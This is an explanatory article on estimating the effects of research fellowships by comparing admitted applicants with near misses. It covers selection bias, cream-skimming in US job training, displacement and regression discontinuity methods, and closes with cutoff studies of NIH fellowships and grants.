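# Comparing admitted and near-miss applicants to estimate the effects of research fellowships

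## Why successful alumni do not show that a fellowship works

A research fellowship is a temporary, funded position for doing research, usually early in a career and under supervision. Some fellowships pay a salary for several years at a university, while others last a few months and work more like an apprenticeship. Competitive fellowships receive far more applications than they can fund, so the people who run them have to choose among applicants, and this selection makes the fellowships hard to evaluate.

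MATS is an AI safety research fellowship in Berkeley and London. According to its *Summer 2026* page, it brings together 120 fellows and 100 mentors for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work, and some fellows then stay for another 6 to 12 months. About 2,200 people applied. MATS (2026), an analysis of the selection process, describes a first screen followed by a second stage in which a language model graded each applicant's materials. For the largely experimental "empirical" track, the programme combined these grades into one number. Roughly 600 people went on to the mentors, who ranked the applicants to their own projects. About 120 received offers, and about 63 others were put on a waiting list. A selection score is a number or rank that orders applicants for admission, and the cutoff is the value at which the chance of admission jumps.

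Fellowships tend to report what their alumni went on to do. For example, MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but gives no comparison group. Estimating the fellowship's effect also requires knowing the counterfactual, meaning how many of these alumni would be working in the field if they had never taken part. An admissions process that is good at finding capable, motivated people will produce a high figure even if the fellowship changes nothing.

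### Effect and selection

Statisticians describe this problem using two potential outcomes for each applicant, Y1 if the person goes through the programme and Y0 if the person does not. Let the outcome be 1 if the applicant works in research two years after the admission decision and 0 otherwise. The effect of the fellowship on that applicant is Y1 − Y0. This effect can depend on the date at which the outcome is measured. If the fellowship only leads someone to enter research a year earlier than they otherwise would have, it has an effect at an early date but none at a later one.

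Nobody ever observes both outcomes for the same person. A fellow reveals Y1 and a rejected applicant reveals Y0, so individual effects stay out of reach, and researchers settle for averages over groups. The obvious average to compute is the difference between admitted and rejected applicants. Duflo, Glennerster and Kremer (2006), in *Using Randomization in Development Economics Research*, show what that difference contains, using schools with and without textbooks. The same steps work for a fellowship. Write E[Y1 | admitted] for the average of Y1 among the people admitted, and suppose that everyone admitted takes part. The raw difference is

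D = E[Y1 | admitted] − E[Y0 | rejected]

Now subtract and add E[Y0 | admitted], the success rate the admitted people would have had without the programme:

D = (E[Y1 | admitted] − E[Y0 | admitted]) + (E[Y0 | admitted] − E[Y0 | rejected])

The first bracket is the average effect on the people admitted. The second is the selection term, which is how much better the admitted would have done than the rejected if the fellowship had never existed. The derivation assumes nothing about the programme, since it only subtracts and adds the same quantity. But that quantity, E[Y0 | admitted], appears in both brackets and cannot be observed. A large D is therefore compatible with a large effect, with no effect, and even with a programme that does some harm to very promising people.

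Suppose, for example, that 70% of fellows and 20% of rejected applicants end up in research, and that 60% of the fellows would have done so without the fellowship. The gap between the groups is 50 percentage points, of which 70 − 60 = 10 are the fellowship's effect and 60 − 20 = 40 are the selection term. With a cohort of 100, the fellowship can truthfully list 70 alumni in research, although it raised the number by only 10. A second fellowship might take people with only a 20% chance of a research career and raise that chance to 45%. Its alumni record would look much worse, but its effect would be 25 points, two and a half times as large.

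The selection term can also be negative. The chapter *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* in *Causal Inference: The Mixtape* describes a hypothetical in which a perfect doctor knows how long each of ten cancer patients would live after surgery and after chemotherapy, and always picks the better option. The surgery patients live 7 years on average and would have lived only 2.6 on chemotherapy, so surgery gives them 4.4 extra years on average. But the chemotherapy patients live 7.4 years on average, so comparing the two groups makes surgery look slightly harmful. The selection term is 2.6 − 7.4 = −4.8, and adding it to the true effect of 4.4 gives the observed difference of −0.4. A fellowship that scores applicants on research skill more plausibly has a positive selection term, but its size has to be estimated from data.

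### Cream-skimming in US job training

Cream-skimming means admitting people who were likely to succeed anyway, so that outcomes look good whatever the programme does. Much of what economists know about it comes from the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982, which for most of two decades was the main US federal training programme for disadvantaged workers. More than 600 local centres ran it. The statute described training as an investment whose return was increased employment and earnings, but centres earned extra money when their trainees had high employment rates and wages at the end of training or 13 weeks later. In the notation above, the goal was Y1 − Y0 and the reward was for Y1, as Barnow and Smith (2004) explain in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, report that these rewards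 could add as much as 20 to 30% to a successful centre's regular budget.

There were respectable reasons for rewarding placement rates, even though they were the wrong measure. They are quick and cheap to collect, whereas estimating Y0, the outcome participants would have had without the program, requires a comparison group, takes years and invites argument about method. Fellowships face a similar temptation to judge themselves by how well their alumni do.

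Elizabeth Dole, then Secretary of Labor, called JTPA the most successful training programme undertaken, citing the 68% of finishers who found jobs. Critics answered that the centres had chosen employable people. *Reality or Illusion* (Anderson, Burkhauser and Raymond, 1992) tested this in Tennessee by comparing the records of about 9,100 trainees with a survey sample of people eligible for the programme. High school dropouts and people on disability benefits were both harder to place and less likely to be trainees. If the centres had drawn trainees at random from everyone eligible, the estimated placement rate would have fallen from 69.4% to 56.7%. The version published in 1993 gives a smaller drop, from 70.7% to 61.6%. Selection therefore raised the placement rate by about 9 to 13 points, much less than the critics had implied. Even the adjusted rates of 57% and 62% don't measure the effect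 of training, because some of those people would have found work without it.

The Tennessee comparison sets trainees against all eligible people, many of whom had steady jobs and no reason to apply, so it mixes the choices of staff with the choices of applicants. The same problem arises with fellowships. Comparing admitted with rejected applicants removes that part of the problem, since everyone compared wanted to get in. In *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996) used data on everyone who applied to one centre over two years and found the opposite of cream-skimming. Caseworkers preferred the least employable applicants, despite the financial reward for doing otherwise. The evidence that they picked the people who would gain most was weak. This was only one centre out of 600, and the rest may have behaved differently, but it shows that the direction of selection depends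 on what the selectors care about.

More damagingly, participants' outcomes were a poor guide to how much one training programme helped them. A large experiment at 16 centres randomly assigned accepted applicants either to the programme or to a group excluded from it for 18 months, so the two groups had the same Y0 on average and the difference between their outcomes estimated the effect. Heckman and colleagues divided the participants into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and training centre, and found that the subgroups with the best placement results were mostly not the ones that training helped most. No measure of placement results explained more than about 12% of the variation in effects, and the strongest relationship was negative, with groups of women who had higher wages on leaving the programme showing smaller gains in employment. The only encouraging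 result, that groups of men with more people in work at 13 weeks had larger earnings gains, was statistically marginal. Some of the weakness is surely noise, since effects estimated for small subgroups are imprecise and therefore hard to predict.

Other studies support the same conclusion, however. Of the seven that Barnow and Smith review, six found a negative, mixed or absent relationship between performance measures and impact. The exception was a programme that trained a fairly uniform group of welfare recipients only as home health aides. The Job Corps, a federal training programme for young people, is perhaps the most relevant case for anyone who wants to rank fellowships by their alumni. Evaluators compared centres that had ranked in the top third nationally for three consecutive years with centres that had ranked in the bottom third for as long, and found no systematic difference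 in their experimentally measured effects.

Cream-skimming is efficient if the people who would do well anyway are also those who gain most. In JTPA, Heckman and colleagues found that the gain for women was roughly constant across most of the earnings range, assuming that training did not change who earned more than whom. Whether centres took stronger or weaker candidates therefore made little difference to the total gain. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) later found again that cream-skimming caused little loss of efficiency and possibly a small gain. A fellowship may therefore have good grounds for admitting the strongest applicants, but it cannot then use their success as evidence of its effect.

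### Benefit to fellows, gain to the field and the case for expansion

Even if we knew the fellowship's effect on fellows, people would draw unsupported conclusions from it, because "does the fellowship work?" can mean several things.

Asking whether a fellowship works can mean asking whether the people it admitted benefited. The first bracket of the identity gives their average benefit, but an average of 10 points may well include some fellows who gained a career and a few who would have done better elsewhere.

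Whether a fellowship works can also mean whether the field gained a researcher. If the fellowship gets a fellow a post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, the fellow has benefited, but the field has no more researchers than it would have had anyway. Economists call this displacement. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues measured it in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), which studied a French scheme that helped young, educated job seekers find work. They randomly set the share of job seekers who would be offered help in each of 235 local labour markets, from none to all, and then randomly chose the individuals. They could then compare job seekers who were not offered help in places where many others were with job seekers in places where nobody was. After eight months, the people assigned to help were more likely to have a stable job. The gains faded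 and seem to have come partly from job seekers outside the scheme losing out, especially where jobs were scarce, and the net benefit was very small.

Displacement, where fellows take posts that others would have filled, also distorts the comparison between admitted and rejected applicants. Duflo and colleagues note that even a randomised comparison assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses, meaning applicants who were narrowly rejected, compete for the same 80 research posts. Without the fellowship, each group would fill 40. The fellowship makes fellows more attractive to employers, so they fill 50 and the near misses fill 30. The comparison shows a gap of 20 percentage points, but the fellowship raised the fellows' employment rate by only 10 points and did not increase the number of researchers in the field. The loss to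 others should be smaller where posts are empty because too few people are qualified, or where fellows create posts by founding new organisations. Judging how closely a field resembles either case requires information about its employers, which following up applicants will not provide.

A funder may instead want to know whether the programme should admit more people. That depends on the effect on the next people in line, which can differ a good deal from the average effect. In the invented cohort, the average gain would be 10 points if the 50 highest-scoring fellows gained nothing and the 50 lowest-scoring gained 20 points each, and expansion would then look attractive. If the highest-scoring fellows had gained the 20 points instead and the lowest-scoring nothing, the average would be the same but expansion would look poor. A larger cohort might also leave mentors with less time for each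 fellow, making the programme somewhat weaker for everyone.

Several kinds of evidence can help estimate how often fellows would have succeeded without the fellowship. Cutoff comparisons, of which regression discontinuity is the formal version, use applicants who narrowly missed admission. Statistical adjustment uses rejected applicants with recorded backgrounds similar to the fellows'. Randomised admission compares acceptable candidates who were admitted by lottery with those who were not. Self-report relies on what fellows think they would have done.

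## How a comparison at the admission cutoff isolates an effect

The psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced the cutoff comparison in 1960 to study a merit award for American high-school students. Students above a threshold on a national scholarship test received a certificate and some publicity, while those just below it received only a letter of commendation. The certificate holders would be expected to do better later anyway because they had scored higher, so Thistlethwaite and Campbell plotted later outcomes against test scores and looked for a break at the threshold. They found one in the chance of winning a scholarship, which suggested that the recognition itself had helped. They found no convincing break in students' attitudes or career plans, although a more conventional analysis of the same data had suggested effects on those too. According to Lee and Lemieux's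 *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, the method attracted little attention among economists until the late 1990s, when they began using it to study financial aid and class sizes.

The idea is that if a fellowship's cutoff is 70, an applicant who scores 70.1 and one who scores 69.9 are probably much the same, so a large average difference in what becomes of such people is probably due to the fellowship. To make this precise, write S for the selection score and c for the cutoff, and suppose for now that everyone at or above c takes part and nobody below it does. Statisticians call this a sharp design. A regression discontinuity study estimates

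τ = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

which is the average outcome as scores approach the cutoff from above, minus the average outcome as they approach it from below. Researchers observe Y1 (with the fellowship) above the cutoff and Y0 (without it) below. Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw proved in 2001 that τ equals E[Y1 − Y0 | S = c], the average effect on applicants exactly at the cutoff, provided that E[Y1 | S = s] and E[Y0 | S = s] are both continuous there.

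Continuity removes the selection term that biases the raw comparison of all admitted with all rejected applicants. Near the cutoff, that term is the average Y0 of the narrow winners minus the average Y0 of the near misses. If average Y0 changes smoothly with the score, this difference shrinks to zero as the comparison is limited to scores closer to the cutoff. Narrow winners and near misses may still be very different from typical applicants, and the score may predict success strongly. The assumption only rules out a jump in average Y0 at the cutoff. Nobody can verify it directly, because nobody observes Y0 for the narrow winners.

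The comparison estimates a local effect, which holds for applicants near the cutoff but not necessarily for others. This is less of a drawback for a funder considering expansion. In *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a report for the US Institute of Education Sciences, Peter Schochet points out that the effect at the cutoff is relevant to whether a programme should admit the people just beyond it. The estimate is less useful for judging how a fellowship affects its strongest fellows, since estimating effects far from the cutoff requires further assumptions.

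### Estimating the gap

Hardly anyone scores exactly at the cutoff, so researchers have to use people some way from it. The usual method is local linear regression. The researcher first chooses a bandwidth h, the distance from the cutoff within which an applicant still counts, and discards everyone else. Next the researcher fits one straight line to the outcomes of the near misses and another to those of the narrow winners. The estimate is the vertical gap between the two lines where they meet the cutoff. A single regression does both fits at once:

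Y = a + τA + b(S − c) + dA(S − c)

Here A is 1 for admitted applicants and 0 for rejected ones, b is the slope below the cutoff, b + d is the slope above it, and τ is the gap. Many researchers also give more weight to applicants closer to the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 70 and the bandwidth is 10 points. Among near misses, the share who later work in research rises from 20% at a score of 60 to 30% just below 70. Among narrow winners, it rises from 38% at 70 to 48% at 80. If scores are evenly spread, the two groups average 25% and 43%, a difference of 18 percentage points. However, lines fitted to each group are only 8 points apart at the cutoff. The other 10 points arise because people with higher scores tend to do better on both sides of it. Cutting the bandwidth to 2 points would reduce the simple difference to 10 points, but only a fifth of the applicants would remain, and the estimate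 would be more than twice as imprecise.

Choosing the bandwidth means balancing these two problems. A wide bandwidth keeps more people, but a straight line may fit them badly, and the curvature can then create a false jump or hide a real one. A narrow bandwidth makes a straight line more plausible but leaves less data. The standard procedures choose the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error. Fitting a flexible curve to all the data instead often performs poorly at the cutoff. Dong and Kolesár (2021), in *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?*, recommend setting an upper limit on how sharply the true relationship can bend, calculating the worst bias that such bending could cause, and widening the confidence interval accordingly. The interval then accounts for curvature, provided the limit is right.

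Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020) work through a medical example in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*. South African guidelines in 2011 and 2012 offered HIV patients immediate drug treatment if a blood test showed fewer than 350 CD4 immune cells per microlitre. Bor and colleagues had followed 11,306 newly diagnosed patients to find out whether immediate treatment kept them in care. Eckles and colleagues fitted lines on either side of 350 and estimated that immediate treatment raised the share still in care after a year by 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 25. To allow for curvature, they extended the interval 2.18 standard errors each way instead of the conventional 1.96.

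### When the score only partly decides who takes part

Few fellowships follow a score so strictly. Some people decline their offers, others come off a waiting list, and committees make exceptions. Imbens and Lemieux (2008), in *Regression discontinuity designs*, define the method broadly enough to include rules under which the threshold determines treatment only in part. If crossing the cutoff raises the probability of taking part without taking it from zero to one, the design is fuzzy. The size of that increase is the first stage, and the estimated effect is

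effect = (jump in average outcome at c) / (jump in share taking part at c)

Suppose 80% of applicants just above the cutoff take part and 20% of those just below do, a first stage of 60 percentage points. If the share working in research jumps by 6 points at the cutoff, the estimated effect is 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. Dividing by 0.6 is reasonable because the cutoff changed participation for only 60% of people near it, and those people must account for the whole jump in outcomes. The estimate therefore applies only to them, not to applicants whom the committee would have taken regardless or who would have declined anyway.

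This requires two more assumptions. Crossing the cutoff must not lead anyone to skip a fellowship they would otherwise have joined, which is usually easy to believe. It must also affect outcomes only through participation, which is more doubtful for a prestigious fellowship because someone who turns down an offer can still mention it to employers.

When the first stage is close to zero, the ratio is almost useless. Suppose the jump in outcomes is 3 points, with a standard error of 4. Dividing by a first stage of 0.6 gives an effect of 5 points with a standard error of about 7, which is imprecise but informative. Dividing by 0.05 gives 60 points with a standard error of 80, and even that standard error is optimistic because it treats the first stage as known. If the first stage's own standard error is also 0.05, the true first stage could easily be zero or slightly negative, and the estimated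 effect could be very large in either direction. Dividing by 0.05 also multiplies any bias in the jump in outcomes by twenty. Feir, Lemieux and Marmer showed in 2016 that the usual significance tests are unreliable when the first stage is this weak, and proposed a corrected test.

However, no correction can supply the missing information. Researchers with a weak first stage can still report the jump in outcomes, which is the effect of crossing the cutoff, but that jump will be small if the cutoff barely changes who takes part. Even when the first stage is not weak, halving it halves the jump in outcomes that a given effect produces, so a study needs about four times as many people to detect the effect.

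### Checking that people near the cutoff are comparable

The comparison fails if applicants or staff can put particular people on a chosen side of the cutoff. Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare (2017) describe the requirement as ruling out precise manipulation of the score. Applicants can work hard on their applications without biasing the comparison, as long as they cannot be sure of landing just above the cutoff, and most fellowship applicants do not know where it will be. Staff are the greater worry. If a reviewer likes a candidate and raises their score from 69 to 71 to get them over the cutoff, someone with unusually good prospects moves from the near misses to the narrow winners, and the fellowship looks better than it is.

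One check for tampering with scores is to count the applicants near the cutoff. Without tampering, there should be about as many just above it as just below, so an excess above, called bunching, is a warning. The check is weak in small programmes. Suppose 100 applicants score near the cutoff, evenly split, and staff move ten from below it to above it. The count becomes 60 above and 40 below, but chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time, so a conventional test would miss the tampering. Counting doesn't help with a ranked list, because every rank has exactly one person. An analyst who has only ranks would need the scores from before the committee's discussion to detect tampering.

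A more useful check in such cases is to repeat the estimate with an outcome that the fellowship cannot have changed, such as publications before the application. There should be no jump in this outcome between near misses and narrow winners. Researchers who test twenty such outcomes should expect one to show a significant jump by chance, so it makes sense to choose the important ones in advance. Finding no significant jump is reassuring only if the study could have detected one large enough to matter, and a study with 20 people on each side usually could not.

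Researchers can also test placebo cutoffs. If the real cutoff was 70, they can take only the rejected applicants and estimate the jump at 60. Since admission does not change at 60, a large jump there suggests that the method can produce an apparent effect from curvature or noise alone. Researchers can also vary the bandwidth, as Bor and colleagues did with the HIV data. An effect that appears at one bandwidth but vanishes at slightly different ones is not very credible.

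A study can pass all of these checks and still mislead, so researchers also have to know what else happens at the cutoff. If a university automatically gives a travel grant to everyone the fellowship admits, the jump in outcomes at the cutoff combines the effects of both awards. Counting applicants or comparing their prior records would not reveal this.

### Small samples and ranked lists

Local linear regression needs enough people near the cutoff to fit a line on each side, and a fellowship with 15 applicants there has too few. The alternative is local randomisation, in which researchers choose a narrow window around the cutoff, assume that which side each person in it fell on was effectively random, and analyse those people like a small experiment. *The Local Randomization Framework for Regression Discontinuity Designs* describes this method as replacing assumptions about the shape of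 the relationship between score and outcome with an assumption about how admission came about near the cutoff.

Suppose the window holds ten narrow winners and ten near misses, and seven of the winners and three of the near misses end up in research. To test whether the fellowship had any effect, the researcher keeps the outcomes fixed and reshuffles the labels "admitted" and "rejected" in every possible way. About 18% of the reshuffles give a split at least as uneven as seven to three, so the result could easily be luck. Only 2.3% give a split at least as uneven as eight to two. The main advantage of this calculation is that it is exact for any number of people, but with groups this small, a fellowship would have to raise the success rate from 20% to 80% to produce an eight-to-two split in a typical sample.

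The window should be narrow enough to make it believable that applicants' positions within it are random. A common procedure starts with the people closest to the cutoff and widens the window for as long as the two sides have similar prior records. If position were truly random, outcomes would show no trend on either side of the cutoff, but Eckles and colleagues argue that real data rarely look like this. They also object that randomisation cannot justify any procedure that uses the data to choose the window. Subtracting the trend from the outcomes first would help only if the researcher has estimated the trend correctly.

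These objections are serious for large samples but less so for small ones. In the invented fellowship, success rises by one percentage point with each point of score, so comparing applicants within 3 points of the cutoff would leave a selection term of about 3 percentage points. With ten people on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 22 percentage points, so the trend is a minor problem. With 1,000 on each side, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, and ignoring the trend would be a mistake.

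Ranked lists are also difficult to analyse because applicants one place apart can differ in quality by almost any amount. The gap between ranks 30 and 31 may be tiny while the gap between 1 and 2 is large. If each mentor chooses from a separate list, the programme also has many cutoffs. The guide to the method by Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2023) covers scores with few distinct values and designs with several cutoffs. An analyst can record how far each applicant was from the relevant cutoff and pool the lists, but the pooled estimate is then an average over mentors whose applicants may differ considerably.

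### Noise in the score that decides admission

Reviewers disagree, so the same applicant might get a different score from another panel. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between applicants rather than noise. Low reliability is bad for choosing fellows, but it helps a comparison at the cutoff because two people of equal ability can land on opposite sides by luck. In a 2008 study of close elections to the US House of Representatives, David Lee showed that when people cannot control their scores precisely, the outcome right at the threshold is as good as random. Smooth noise in the score also supports the continuity assumption, because it makes the mix of abilities almost the same just above the cutoff as just below.

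Most studies mention this noise as reassurance, then fit lines as usual. Eckles and colleagues use it to compute the estimate. They assume that each person has a true level U, that the deciding score equals U plus noise of a known distribution, and that the noise is unrelated to how the person would fare with or without treatment. They cannot observe U, but they can use the noise distribution to calculate how often people at each true level would score above and below the cutoff. They then choose weights so that people at each true level count about equally on both sides. The remaining imbalance limits how large the bias can be.

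The noise estimate for the HIV patients came from 553 people whose blood a laboratory had tested twice. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.19 on a logarithmic scale, so a patient with a true count of 350 would typically get a reading anywhere from about 290 to 420. Treatment was therefore close to random for patients near the threshold. The noise-based estimate was an 11-point increase in the share still in care, with an interval from 1 to 21. This is less precise than the 16-point estimate from the fitted lines, but it doesn't depend on those lines being the right shape. A fellowship could estimate the noise in its own scores by having separate reviewers score the same sample of applications. Eckles and colleagues show that underestimating the noise only makes the estimated effect less precise.

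The requirement that noise be unrelated to prospects is harder to meet for fellowships than for blood tests. Suppose reviewers give extra points to applicants who write confidently, and confident writers also do better with employers. Even if confidence has nothing to do with research ability, it predicts the outcome, so the extra points don't count as noise here. Scoring each application twice would not reveal the problem, because two reviewers who share this preference would agree with each other.

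Even when scores are very noisy, a group of admitted applicants can differ in true quality from a group that just missed out. Suppose a programme admits the top tenth of its applicants, and we compare them with the next tenth. If scores are normally distributed, the top tenth average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean and the next tenth 1.04, a difference of about 0.71. If the reliability is 0.5, meaning that half the variation in scores is noise, true quality differs between the groups by 0.71 × √0.5, or about 0.5 of its own standard deviation. Goldberger shows in *Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects* that selecting on a noisy test shrinks the gap in true ability only by the square root of the test's reliability. Even at a reliability of 0.25, the groups would differ by about 0.36 standard deviations.

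If each standard deviation of true quality raises the chance of a research career by 15 percentage points, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations makes a fellowship with no effect appear to add 7 or 8 points. Comparing only applicants near the cutoff reduces this bias much more than relying on noise in the scores. The 2% of applicants just above the same cutoff and the 2% just below it differ by only 0.11 standard deviations in score and, at a reliability of 0.5, by about 0.08 in true quality. But in a pool of 1,000 applicants, each of these groups has only 20 people.

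### When the recorded score is not the one that decided

Noise is a problem when it makes the recorded score differ from the score the committee used. For example, a programme may have kept its first-round scores but made its decisions after interviews. Suppose the deciding score equals the recorded score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. Someone whose recorded score is 5 points below the cutoff then has a 16% chance of admission, someone exactly at the cutoff has a 50% chance, and someone 5 points above has an 84% chance. The chance of admission rises steadily with the recorded score, without a jump anywhere. A fuzzy design, by contrast, still has a jump in the probability of treatment, as *Estimating the Variance of Measurement Errors in Running Variables* (2017) points out. Here the first stage is zero, and *Regression Discontinuity Design with Continuous Measurement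 Error in the Running Variable* (Davezies and Le Barbanchon, 2017) states that the standard method can no longer identify the effect.

Adjusting for the recorded score does not solve the problem. Goldberger imagines a programme with no effect whose staff split people at the average of true ability, while the analyst has only a noisy test. He had remedial education in mind, where the programme looks harmful because the weaker half gets it. By the same algebra, a programme that takes the stronger half looks beneficial. With a test reliability of 0.5, the two halves differ by 1.6 standard deviations of true ability, and an analyst who adjusts for the test score still finds a false benefit of about 1.2. If the staff had used the test score itself, the same adjustment would have removed the entire bias, because admission would then add no information about ability beyond the score. An admissions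 committee that knows more about applicants than it records is somewhere between these cases.

Some differences between the recorded score and the one used for admission are harmless. Dong and Kolesár surveyed regression discontinuity papers in leading economics journals and found that 23% used a mismeasured score, mostly because of rounding or grouping. They show that researchers can treat the recorded score as the one used for admission if everyone's recorded score is on the correct side of the cutoff and average potential outcomes vary smoothly with the recorded score. If a committee ranked people on exact averages but the records contain whole numbers, the analyst may have to drop everyone recorded at the cutoff value, because only some of them were admitted. The estimate then refers to people whose recorded score equals the cutoff, a slightly broader group than those exactly at the true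 one. This method works when the errors are small and have a known maximum. If an interview could move anyone by 20 points, the analyst would have to discard everyone within 20 points of the cutoff, leaving few applicants close enough to it to compare.

### Why the design needs more people than a randomised trial

Even with a perfect record of the deciding score, a cutoff study needs a larger sample than a randomised trial to estimate an effect equally precisely. Admission at a cutoff is correlated with the score, unlike in a trial, so it is harder to separate their effects in a regression. If the correlation is ρ, the variance of the estimated effect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). Goldberger calculates this for a programme that admits the higher-scoring half of a normally distributed population, where ρ² is 2/π, or about 0.64, and the factor is 2.75. In that case, a cutoff study of 275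 people is as precise as a randomised trial of 100. The factor doesn't depend on the reliability of the score, and in a companion paper Goldberger (1972) found the same loss of precision when the effect varies with ability.

Schochet calculated the multiplier for other distributions and admission rates in his IES report:

| Distribution of scores | Half admitted | A quarter admitted | A tenth admitted |
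|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.75 | 2.17 | 1.52 |
| Uniform | 4.00 | 2.29 | 1.35 |
| Two well-separated humps | 5.37 | 2.09 | 1.35 |

Ranks are uniformly distributed by construction, so the middle row applies to any study that has only a ranked list. When half the list is admitted, a cutoff study needs 1,000 people in each group to match a trial with 250 in each, according to a World Bank blog post. Schochet (2009) reports in the journal version of the work, *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, that a cutoff study typically needs three to four times as many people as a trial.

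The numbers in the last column are small because they compare the cutoff study with a trial that also admits only a tenth of its participants. Such a trial needs about 2.8 times as many people as one that splits them evenly. Multiplying the two ratios shows that, even for a selective fellowship, the cutoff study needs roughly 4 times as many people as an evenly split trial, whether scores are normal or uniform.

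These multipliers are also probably too low. They assume that the relationship between score and outcome is a straight line with the same slope on both sides of the cutoff, so that the analyst can use every applicant. Researchers who do not trust that assumption use only applicants within a chosen distance of the cutoff, called the bandwidth. Deke and Dragoset's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* used data from four published education studies and found that the design needed between 9 and 17 times as many schools or students as a randomised trial, mainly because of the choice of bandwidth. This range comes from school test scores and may not carry over exactly to fellowships, but it is a better guide than the theoretical 2.75 to how much larger the sample must be for a careful analysis.

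Louie, Rhoads and Mark (2016), in *Challenges to using the regression discontinuity design in educational evaluations*, warn from experience that an underpowered cutoff study may be useless, whereas an underpowered trial may still have some value. A small trial gives an unbiased estimate that others can pool with their own, but in a small cutoff study the evaluator must choose between a bandwidth that includes very few people and one so wide that the selection term returns. Louie and colleagues advise building a randomised trial into the design where possible, for instance by drawing lots among the applicants closest to the cutoff.

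## Cutoff studies of NIH fellowships and grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds more biomedical research than any other agency and keeps records of the applicants it rejects, so it can supply the large samples that cutoff studies need. Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used applications from 1980 to 2000 for two kinds of award. The F32 is a postdoctoral fellowship that pays recent doctoral graduates a stipend for up to three years. The R01 is NIH's standard research grant, which supports a specific project for up to five years and averaged $1.7 million in their sample. F32 applicants averaged about 32 years old and R01 applicants about 46, so the F32 results are more relevant to early-career fellowships.

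### From review scores to a cutoff

Each reviewer marks an application from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). NIH averages the marks and multiplies by 100 to get a priority score between 100 and 500. NIH's institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute, have separate budgets, so there is no universal cutoff. The score an applicant needs depends on how much money the institute has and how many good applications it receives. Jacob and Lefgren reconstructed each cutoff by assuming the institute made its awards strictly in order of score. If an institute made 40 awards, for example, the cutoff was the 40th-best score. They then measured each applicant's distance from the relevant cutoff and pooled the data across institutes and years.

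Institutes did not always follow the scores, so a sharp design was impossible. Among F32 applicants, 7% of those who missed the cutoff got the fellowship anyway, and 26% of those who made it did not get the fellowship, some because they turned it down for another job. After adjusting for the tendency of better-scoring applicants to win, Jacob and Lefgren found that making the cutoff raised the chance of an F32 by 34 percentage points (standard error about 1). This first-stage effect is far below the 100 points of a sharp design, but it is large and precisely estimated.

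For R01s the main complication was resubmission. About 48% of applicants who missed the cutoff eventually won the grant, often by revising the same proposal, so the chance of eventual funding jumped by only 16 percentage points at the cutoff. (The 48% comes from the paper's tables. It fits better than the 24% in the paper's text with the 72% of all applications that eventually succeeded.) Jacob and Lefgren also used the change in slope at the cutoff. Nearly everyone who made the cutoff got funded regardless of score, while among those who missed it the chance of eventual funding fell steadily as scores got worse. If the grant increases later output, output should also fall faster with worse scores among those who missed. The resulting estimate leaves out people who would have won on resubmission, because missing the cutoff did not change whether they got the money.

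Jacob and Lefgren included applicants within 100 points of the cutoff for F32s and within 200 points for R01s, and modelled output as a quadratic function of score. These bandwidths are wide on a scale from 100 to 500, so the estimates depend a good deal on the quadratic curve having the right shape.

Matching applicants to their later publications was also difficult, because the publication database listed authors only by surname and initials, and 1,662 NIH applicants were named Smith. Jacob and Lefgren kept only applicants whose surname was shared by ten or fewer NIH applicants, which left slightly under half of the applications. They also discarded papers in implausible fields and papers with a conflicting middle initial. A manual check of roughly 2,000 applicants still found an average of 0.12 wrong papers per person per year, or 0.6 over five years, nearly as large as the effects they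 were trying to measure. But wrong matches should be equally common on both sides of the cutoff, so they make the estimates noisier without biasing them. The final samples contained 13,462 F32 applications and 54,742 R01 applications.

### Effects on publications

The table gives the estimated number of extra publications in the five years after the application, with standard errors in brackets.

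| | F32 fellowship | R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference between winners and others | 0.83 (0.10) | 2.58 (0.19) |
| Ordinary regression, adjusting for score, institute and year | 0.67 (0.12) | 1.61 (0.22) |
| The same, also adjusting for background and earlier record | 0.65 (0.10) | 1.18 (0.14) |
| Cutoff estimate | 0.86 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.98) |
| Average number of publications without the award | 4.56 | 14.50 |

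Jacob and Lefgren estimate that each award leads to about one additional publication, an increase of roughly 20% for the F32 and 7% for the R01. The F32 estimate is statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.7 publications, or from 1% to 36%. The R01 interval, from −1.1 to 2.8 publications, includes zero but excludes increases much above 19%.

The cutoff estimates do not differ significantly from the ordinary regression estimates, but this is weak evidence that adjusting for scores and background is good enough. For the F32, the difference is 0.22 with a standard error of 0.41, so ordinary regression could be wrong by as much as the whole effect it reports, and this comparison would probably not detect the error.

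Jacob and Lefgren also applied the cutoff method to publications from before the application, which the award cannot have changed. For the F32, this gave an apparent effect of 0.50 publications (standard error 0.29), on an average of 2.7. That could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the main estimate of 0.86 and more than half its size. The main estimate adjusts for applicants' background and earlier record; without that adjustment, it was 1.26. Other choices of bandwidth and curve gave estimates from 0.66 to 1.91, though the highest had a standard error of 1.25.

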